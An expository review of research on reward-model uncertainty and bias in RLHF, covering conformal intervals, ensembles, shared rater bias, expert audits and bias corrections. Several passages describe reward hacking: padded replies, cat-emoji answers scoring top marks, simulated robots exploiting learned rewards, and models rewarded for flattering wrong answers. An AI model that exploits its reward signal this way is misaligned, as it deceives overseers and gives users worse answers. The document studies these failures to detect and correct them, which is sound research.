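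If new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, at least 90% of their ratings will fall inside the intervals on average. As with calibration, the figure can still be lower for some kinds of cases. Pan and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for individual cases, but it holds only as the amount of held-out data grows without limit, and under further conditions, including that the estimated cut points approach the true ones.

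On UltraFeedback, the model accounted for 79% of the variation in ratings among the half of the answers with the narrowest intervals. A baseline without uncertainty estimates accounted for 56% on a randomly chosen half. On HelpSteer, the model accounted for 54% and the baseline for 36%. The best competing methods reached 77% on UltraFeedback and 53% on HelpSteer. The method adds negligible computation, but it sets aside a fifth of the training data as a held-out set.

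The paper also proposes giving answers with wide intervals less influence during reinforcement learning. In its example, a padded reply to a request for a brief tip scores 20 and a good short reply scores 8. The padded reply pulls the group's average up to 9, so training discourages the good reply. A wide interval around the 20 would stop this. The abstract claims the method reduces such exploitation of the reward model, but the reported experiments test only predictions on fixed datasets. The researchers leave broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work and warn that severe distribution shift could make the intervals unreliable.

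### Why a shared mistake looks safe

If every label in a preference dataset were reversed, a useful warning of wrong scores should change a lot, because nearly every ranking would be backwards. The distance formula doesn't use labels, so its value would stay the same for a given representation. In an ensemble, every score gap would change sign, but the gaps would be as close together as before.

Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels and measured their model's uncertainty. The uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the reversed labels became the consistent majority. They count this as a success, which it is if the aim is to measure how consistent the labels are. But it also means that a reward model trained on consistently wrong labels can become confident in the wrong ranking.

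The same can happen to an ensemble. If 90% of raters prefer a flattering wrong answer to a correct one, and each of ten reward models learns from its own 2,000 labels, almost all of them will score the wrong answer between 2.05 and 2.35 higher than the correct one. They would agree just as closely if 90% of raters had preferred the correct answer.

Pan and colleagues' intervals have the same limitation, because their guarantee applies to ratings. If raters give a confident but false answer 4 out of 5 when it deserves 1, a narrow interval around 4 will contain nearly all future ratings but not the 1.

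Theories of ensembles can exclude this problem by assumption. Banerjee and colleagues treat each reward estimate as the true reward plus random error centred on zero. They simulate a choice among three options, the worst of which has a high but very uncertain estimate. A learner that ignores the uncertainty has a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing at random, and one that allows for it has a 0.15% chance. The improvement depends on the errors being centred on zero. If every estimate contained the same bias towards the worst option, the learner could still choose badly, and the variance would not reveal the bias.

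If a bias affects only some raters, the raters' labels disagree, and a model like Sun's can produce a higher uncertainty estimate. So a bias that misleads half the raters is easier to detect this way than one that misleads nearly all of them.

### What estimates of epistemic uncertainty leave out

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, make a related argument about machine learning in general. Suppose a model estimates a curve f from noisy data. If we could repeat the training on many datasets and with many random starting points, the average squared error at one location would be

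$$\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{(\bar f-f)^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-\bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}},$$

where $\hat f$ is one trained model's prediction and $\bar f$ is the average prediction. Bias and variance are both epistemic, since more knowledge could reduce them. The usual methods estimate only the variance, because computing the bias requires knowing f.

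Their worked example is a regression on artificial data,

$$y=\sin\!\Big(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\Big)+\text{noise},$$

where the noise has a standard deviation of x². Between x = 0 and x = 0.4 the curve swings up and down about seven and a half times, with hardly any noise. Beyond 0.4 it is smooth but very noisy. Only about 18% of the data lies below 0.4, so the region that is hard to learn is also the sparser one.

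The researchers trained an ensemble of ten small neural networks, each of which predicted both the curve and the noise. Regularisation, which discourages overly complicated functions, kept the networks from following the rapid swings on the left. Their predictions there were clearly wrong, but in much the same way, so the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low. The errors went into its estimate of the noise instead.

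The effect can be large. At x = 0.2, for example, the true value is −0.91 and the noise variance is 0.0016. Suppose all ten networks predict about −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.01 between them. The squared error is about 0.66, so the networks would estimate the noise variance at about 0.66, roughly 400 times too high, while the reported epistemic variance would be only 0.0001. A developer might conclude that the data is very noisy when the error actually comes from the model.

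The ensemble also underestimated the variance. Its members trained on the same data and differed only in their random starting points, so their disagreement didn't reflect how much the predictions would change with a new dataset. The researchers measured the full variance by training ten networks on each of 20 datasets, and the ensemble's estimate was lower. They recommend treating such estimates as a lower bound and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. They add that distance-based methods don't account for systematic bias either.

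The bias in this example comes from regularisation and limited data. Biased raters create a different problem, because in a reward model f would be the raters' own preferences. So even a complete estimate of epistemic uncertainty, including the missing bias term, would not account for the raters' mistake. Held-out labels from the same raters would not reveal it either.

### The reply, and what it rescues

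Hoarau (2026) argues in *Can We Trust Our Models?* that an ensemble can be trusted locally if it passes a test called epistemic calibration. The test groups cases on which the ensemble's members gave the same set of predictions, then compares those predictions with the actual outcomes.

Suppose five models predict 60%, 70%, 70%, 70% and 80% for a group of cases. Their average is 70% and their variance is 0.004. If the outcome occurs in 70% of the cases, the average squared distance between the predictions and that frequency is also 0.004, and the ensemble passes. If the outcome occurs in only 50%, the average squared distance is 0.044, eleven times the reported variance, and the ensemble fails.

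Hoarau's test is stricter than ordinary calibration, in which opposite errors can cancel out. An ensemble fails it if predictions that average 70% across its members come true 80% of the time when the members agree and 60% of the time when they don't.

Hoarau proves that if an ensemble passes this test, the amount of disagreement among its members adds no information about the outcome beyond the average prediction. Two predictions that average 70% come true equally often, whether the members agreed or not. So a developer can trust the average, but can't use the disagreement to choose which of the two predictions to doubt.

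Hoarau presents the result as complementary to Jiménez and colleagues' argument that epistemic uncertainty can't be estimated in full. Hoarau's test checks whether predictions match frequencies in each group. The experiments used artificial data and simple image tasks, not reward models. Some methods that were about equally accurate had considerably different test results, and random forests did worst among the methods the test was designed for. The test also needs a lot of data, because the number of possible groups can grow exponentially with the number of models.

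For reward models, as with ordinary calibration, the result depends on what counts as the outcome. An ensemble that has learned a mistake its raters share can pass if the outcome is the rater's choice. It fails if the outcome is a checked fact, but then the checked facts have exposed the error, and a single reward model with no uncertainty estimate would have failed too. The reply therefore supports only the weak form of the claim, that a developer can verify, group by group, that the model's confidence about its raters is justified.

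### Does accuracy survive optimisation?

Even with perfect labels, a reward model that is accurate on its training distribution may not stay accurate once a language model is trained to score highly on it. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied this mathematically in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure a policy (a rule for choosing actions or answers) by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below ε on that distribution leads to a policy with regret below a limit L.

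Their first result is encouraging. If the data gives every possible action some probability, there is always an ε small enough to make it safe. It is sufficient that

$$\epsilon<\frac{c}{\sqrt2}\;L\;\min_{s,a}D(s,a),$$

where D(s, a) is the probability of action a in situation s, and c is a factor no greater than 1 that depends on the task. The requirement is set by the rarest case in the data. If that case has a probability of one in a million and the regret limit is 0.1, the average error has to be below about 0.00000007 of the range of rewards. The bound is nearly tight, so a cleverer proof would not relax it much.

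For any error level ε, if a bad policy's actions together have a probability below ε in the data, some reward model has an average error within ε but makes that policy look best. The model can be exactly right on all other actions and give its highest scores to these rare ones, which hardly affect the average.

In a summary of the work, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data may contain many harmful answers with low scores, but very few in which a cat emoji replaces every space. If such answers make up 0.1% of the data, a reward model could give all of them the top score and still have an average error of at most 0.1% of the reward range. Many other unusual styles are possible. If ε is 1% and a hundred bad policies have no actions in common, at least one policy's actions must make up 1% or less of the data, so every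 dataset would be unsafe. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model doesn't remove the problem, though it changes how rare the bad actions have to be.

These worst-case results show that a reward model can have a low error and still be dangerous, but not that training is likely to produce one like this. Fluri acknowledges that deep learning usually does better than its worst case, and leaves open how many real failures have this cause.

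In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found such failures in experiments with simulated robots. They labelled 52,326 pairs of robot movements using the true reward, so the labels contained no rater bias. They trained a small neural network on these labels to predict reward, then trained a robot to maximise the predicted reward. For comparison, they trained another robot directly on the true reward.

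| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored these poor policies higher than the good ones, so the robots had optimised the rewards successfully. In the feeding task, nearly all the training movements brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front, and the reward model learned to favour moving the spoon further in that direction instead of closer to the mouth. In front of the face, moving further in that direction also brings the spoon closer to the mouth. Past the mouth, the learned reward keeps rising, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement happened to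 correlate slightly with success in the data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

Test accuracy poorly predicted these problems. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. With two of the four kinds of simulated rater noise, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the robots did far worse. So although Shen and colleagues found that random label noise reduces accuracy only slightly, a reward model trained on noisy labels may still be unsafe to optimise. However, these experiments used small networks on physical tasks, and large language models start with much better representations.

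In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) conclude that good coverage of a language model's answers is probably unrealistic, based on estimates of how far the model moves from its preference data. They cite a report by Bai and colleagues that, during reinforcement learning, the average ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and under the original exceeded e²⁵, or about 70 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between the 7-billion- and 2-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma, one of which might supply the preference data for training the other.

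Those figures exaggerate the change in some respects, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens (words or parts of words). In a 300-token answer, a ratio of e²⁵ requires each token to be only about 9% more likely on average. The new answers could still have the same features as the old ones, in which case the reward model would remain accurate. Zhang, Ton and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence of a harmful shift, because they measured distance in the reward model's own representation. In their experiment, uncertainty rose during ordinary training along with the error in the scores.

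A good measure of coverage should flag answers full of cat emojis, or a spoon behind a patient's head, because they are far from most of the training data. Acting on the warning is harder. When Tien and colleagues penalised their robots for leaving the training distribution, performance got even worse because the robots learned to exploit the penalty too. The penalties in the language model experiments worked better.

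Low uncertainty doesn't show that a score is correct, and assuming it does could make biased labels harder to find. Suppose a developer has experts review the 5% of answers with the highest uncertainty and accepts the rest. The experts would mostly see strange formats, rare languages and unusual topics. If the reward model scored a flattering but wrong answer above a correct one in an ordinary conversation, they would seldom see it, because thousands of labels with the same bias would have made the uncertainty low.

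## How can a well-covered region be checked and corrected?

To find mistakes that most raters share, a developer has to sample ordinary comparisons that the model scores confidently and check them against a standard that doesn't come from the same raters.

### Standards independent of the raters

A reward model is easiest to check against an independent standard on tasks with verifiable answers, such as programs that the developer can run. But a model that ranks programs well may still rank medical advice badly, so checking most categories with dense training data requires experts with time and access to sources.

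*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a useful protocol for relabelling. Annotators saw a reference answer and two anonymous responses, but not which model wrote each response or which response the automatic scorer preferred. They judged correctness first, and considered length, fluency and formatting only to break ties. They could also declare a tie or say they couldn't judge instead of guessing. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with PhDs ranked research reports separately, discussed their differences, and discarded any case they couldn't settle. Discarding cases makes the labels cleaner but probably removes the hardest comparisons, so a reward model's accuracy on the remaining cases may overstate its accuracy overall.

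Experts also disagree. When three experts labelled claims in weather reports for *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), any two gave the same label only 46 to 57% of the time, though they differed by more than one step on the scale in just 10 to 14% of cases. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to mental health prompts. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the responses rather than the raters, was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40.

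A low correlation can occur because the responses are similar in quality, but the psychiatrists also differed consistently, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one prioritized safety, another keeping the person engaged, and the third cultural context. Averaging their ratings would produce a compromise between these priorities rather than a correct answer. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such disagreement is, but their ratings show that expert labels can't always be treated as the truth.

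AI judges are cheaper, but the result can depend heavily on which judge is used. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 suspicious pairs among the 8,552 in HH-RLHF's test set. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of them to be mislabeled. At least two of three AI judges considered the label wrong in 118 cases, and all three did in only 38. Agreement was higher in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), where four AI judges agreed 94% of the time on whether a legal answer was correct. They agreed 84% of the time on whether it was faithful to its sources, but they would have agreed 75% of the time by chance.

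Another check is to compare pairs of answers that differ in one feature, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* does. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an outside audit of this kind on an 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which was trained on carefully curated data. The auditors rewrote answers to change one attribute at a time while keeping the length the same. The reward model gave higher scores for 10 of 17 attributes that a leading language model marked down, including triple spaces between words and a fabricated quotation from a named official. A fabricated quotation is a fault whatever raters think, so that finding doesn't depend on the AI judge's preferences. The audit shows the direction of the model's biases, but not how often they decide an ordinary comparison.

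### An audit of one dense category

Suppose a developer randomly draws 200 held-out comparisons from a category with plenty of training data, such as everyday medical questions. Experts relabel them without seeing the original labels. The reward model matches the original labels on 170 comparisons and the experts on 130. Its label accuracy is 85%, and its true accuracy is 65% if the experts are always right.

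These totals fit many patterns of disagreement, including this one:

| | Model matches the experts | Model doesn't match the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Model matches the original label | 120 | 50 |
| Model doesn't match the original label | 10 | 20 |

Here the raters and experts disagree on 60 comparisons, and the model agrees with the raters on 50 of them. The totals alone are consistent with anywhere from 40 to 100 disagreements, so the developer should publish the full table. With these counts, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap is about 13 to 27 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap.

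Expert error is a more serious worry. If the experts are each time right with a probability of 90%, and their errors are unrelated to the model's, the model's true accuracy t satisfies

$$0.9\,t+0.1\,(1-t)=0.65,$$

which gives about 69%. If the experts are right only 80% of the time, t is 75%. Without the assumption of unrelated errors, 20 expert mistakes would allow a true accuracy anywhere from 55% to 75%. For the model's true accuracy to equal its label accuracy of 85%, the experts would have to be wrong on at least 40 of the 200 comparisons, including 40 on which the model disagreed with them. The experts could also share some of the raters' mistakes, such as trusting a confident tone, and then even 65% could be too high.

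The gap could also have different causes. Raters may have missed factual errors, or they may have followed different instructions from the experts. If the developer asked raters which answer they liked and asked experts which was more accurate, both groups could have done their jobs well. The developer could test this by giving the experts' instructions to a new group of ordinary raters. The developer could also read the 50 comparisons in which the model and raters both disagreed with the experts. If the favoured answer sounded more confident in 40 of them, the next step would be to test the effect of confidence with controlled pairs.

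To learn whether density matters, the developer needs to repeat the audit in a similar category with little training data. Suppose the model matched 140 original labels and 130 expert labels there. Denser data would then be associated with a 15-point gain in predicting raters' labels but no gain in ranking the better answer higher.

### Adjusting for each rater's scale

One way to improve a reward model is to use more information about the raters. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts from the fact that people use rating scales differently. One person's 70 may be another's 85. The method leaves the reward model unchanged and fits a line for each rater j,

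$$\text{rating}=\alpha_j\,r(x)+\beta_j+\text{error},$$

where r(x) is the reward model's score, α is the rater's scale and β is the rater's offset. A line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, so the method pulls each estimate towards the population average. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

$$\omega=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V},$$

where τ² is the variance between raters and V is the uncertainty in that rater's estimate. Suppose a rater's offset seems to be 12 points above average, with τ² = 100 and V = 25. The weight is 0.8, and the method uses an offset of 9.6 points above average.

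On PRISM, with 1,394 raters, this reduced the typical error in predicting a rating from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100 (8.58%), compared with using one line for all raters. Most of the gain came from the offsets, since correcting those alone reduced the error by 7.46%. The offsets still produced a gain when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they contained no information. The method made predictions worse for 28% of raters, and it needs about five ratings from a person before it helps. It also failed badly with some reward models trained to score coherence.

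PEBS can't remove a bias that all raters share. If every rater adds 10 points for a confident tone, the reward model has already learned that bonus, and the population average contains it. The correction also can't change which of two answers ranks higher for a given rater if that rater's slope is positive. Raj proves this, and pair accuracy was 68.34% before and after correction. Raj also used the corrected scores to relabel pairs and retrain language models. This raised pair accuracy on held-out users, but the results still depend on ratings from PRISM's raters.

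### Separating the score from the disagreement

Like Sun and colleagues, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each answer a mean r and a standard deviation s, which here stands for how much people disagree about the answer. The chance of preferring A to B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every r and every s leaves this probability unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore can't fix the size of either.

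Each answer also gets two "anchor" labels, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold and above a high one. If the thresholds are −1 and 1, an answer with an 84% chance of passing the low one and a 16% chance of passing the high one has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer with chances of 69% and 31% has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2, which means people disagree more about its quality.

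A 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref with one set of anchors from an AI judge scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same votes. On PPE-P, a set of human preferences, the anchored model scored slightly lower, at 58.2% compared with 59.3%. Anchored models trained on the other datasets mostly did better than Bradley–Terry models on both tests. But the anchors came from AI judges or another reward model, and the Bradley–Terry models were trained without this extra information. Some of the improvement may come from that information rather than from separating score and disagreement.

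Whether anchors can remove a shared bias depends on who labels them. If the anchor labels come from judges who also like a confident tone, the bias stays. If they come from experts who check the facts, they add evidence against the bias, but the training objective still includes the original preferences, so the result may be a compromise. Any correction would come from the experts' judgments, so ordinary labels from the same experts could provide it too.

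### Teaching AI judges to match the spread of opinion

Instead of training AI judges to name a winner, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, train them to state the probability p that raters prefer answer B. In their most successful method, the judge sees one vote y per pair, 1 for B or 0 for A, and receives a reward of

$$1-(p-y)^2.$$

If 70% of raters prefer B, the judge's average reward is 0.79 when it gives B a probability of 70%, 0.75 when it gives 50%, and 0.70 when it gives 100%. The average reward is highest when the judge gives the real proportion, even though it never gets more than one vote on a pair.

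With a fixed budget of 50,000 votes, collecting one vote on each of 50,000 pairs worked better than collecting ten on each of 5,000. The better judge based on Gemma-2-9B matched the majority on 87% of test pairs, compared with 81% for the best untrained baseline. Its calibration error was 8.8%, slightly worse than the 8.3% from simple temperature scaling, though the method clearly improved calibration for a second model. These raters were all one language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas, but the judge also agreed with human majorities on 73% of a separate test set, compared with 66% for GPT-4.

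Matching the spread of opinion can't remove a shared bias, because a judge that matched it perfectly would reproduce the bias. The same Gemma judge scored only 47% on JudgeBench, whose questions have checkable answers. That score is not directly comparable with the 87%, because JudgeBench's questions are hard and it combines the verdicts from showing each pair of answers in both orders.

The method did reduce one systematic bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first or second. Li and colleagues trained on each pair in both orders, reversing the label to match. The Gemma judge's consistency between the two orders was 89%, compared with 81% for the best baseline. This works because order shouldn't affect which answer is better, so the correct label for the swapped pair is known in advance. No similar rule gives the right label when two answers differ in tone and accuracy.

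### A proposed audit of raters' working conditions

Shared bias might also come from raters' working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that give immediate, unconditional emotional validation. If these raters supply a fraction f of the labels, and stress raises their chance of choosing such an answer by δ, the overall chance rises by fδ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, it rises from 0.50 to 0.53, as in the earlier example, and the score gap grows by 0.12.

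Reinforcement learning could then enlarge the effect. In the idealised theory, with a drift penalty of strength λ = 0.1, two answers that started out equally likely would end up with probabilities of about 77% and 23%.

All of these numbers are illustrations. Nobody has measured f or δ, and the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, not from people who compare chatbot answers.

The proposed audit checks finished models for traces of the bias. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts, and situations on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. Software measures features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how much validation it gives relative to practical advice. On the paper's assumptions, general training for warmth should raise these measures on all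 prompts, while the hypothesised bias should raise them mainly on prompts about distress.

The planned pilot would compare three stages of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. It would test the measuring instrument and can't show that stressed raters caused a difference between the stages. GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the new comparisons in that model's training, so the pilot might detect a style passed on by an AI judge.

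A randomised experiment would be more informative. It would give the same comparisons to two groups of raters, one that had just worked on distressing material and one that had just worked on neutral material. If δ were 0.15, about 170 independent labels per group would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting the diluted shift from 0.50 to 0.53 would take about 4,400 per group. The paper mentions such controlled studies and the need for ethical review, but reports no results.

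### Removing one bias can strengthen another

The obvious way to correct a bias found by an audit is to subtract it from the reward. The main objection is that a language model may then exploit something else. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps against the 8B Skywork reward model, with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and four runs at each setting.

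| Measure | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy, free-form answers | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error on trivia | 25% | 30% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers, as intended, but the model also became less accurate on trivia and more confident. A multiple-choice test would have shown no harm. Sycophancy didn't change significantly. The researchers suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words and tends to score lower with reward models.

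The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for that explanation. Stated confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the extra miscalibration came from lower accuracy. The researchers didn't test directly whether the reward for confidence drove the change, or measure whether the model refused more questions. They used one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The 95% interval for accuracy under the heavier penalty was also wide, from 29% to 52%.

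They also tested two published corrections for length bias on five reward models, using best-of-N sampling. One correction cut the average correlation between reward and length across all answers from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N chooses among answers to the same prompt, and there the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. With this correction, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for one reward model. The other correction improved results on general prompts for four of the five reward models.

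A proof in the same paper explains why a fixed test set can miss the problem. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and the three are uncorrelated in the test data. A correction removes length from the sum. After training, average quality changes by

$$-\rho/\lambda,$$

where ρ is the correlation between length and quality in the language model's own answers before training, with each feature scaled to a variance of 1. If its longer answers tend to be better, with ρ = 0.5, removing the reward for length lowers quality. If they tend to be worse, with ρ = −0.5, it raises quality. The results on the test data are identical in both cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer there. Confidence changes by the same formula, using its own correlation with length. If hedged answers are longer, that correlation is negative and confidence rises.

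The proposed remedy is to test the corrected reward model by using it for best-of-N sampling or a short period of reinforcement learning with at least two unrelated language models, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the answers. Developers should also report whether the correction changed the spread of the scores, because halving every score has the same effect on training as doubling the drift penalty. If quality falls, they can try a partial correction. None of the 30 published works the researchers surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had succeeded without shifting the bias elsewhere.

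Such a test covers only the features someone has chosen to measure, and it needs an independent way to judge quality. In the medical example, the developer would have to train the language model against the corrected reward model, sample new answers from it, and ask the experts to judge those as well.
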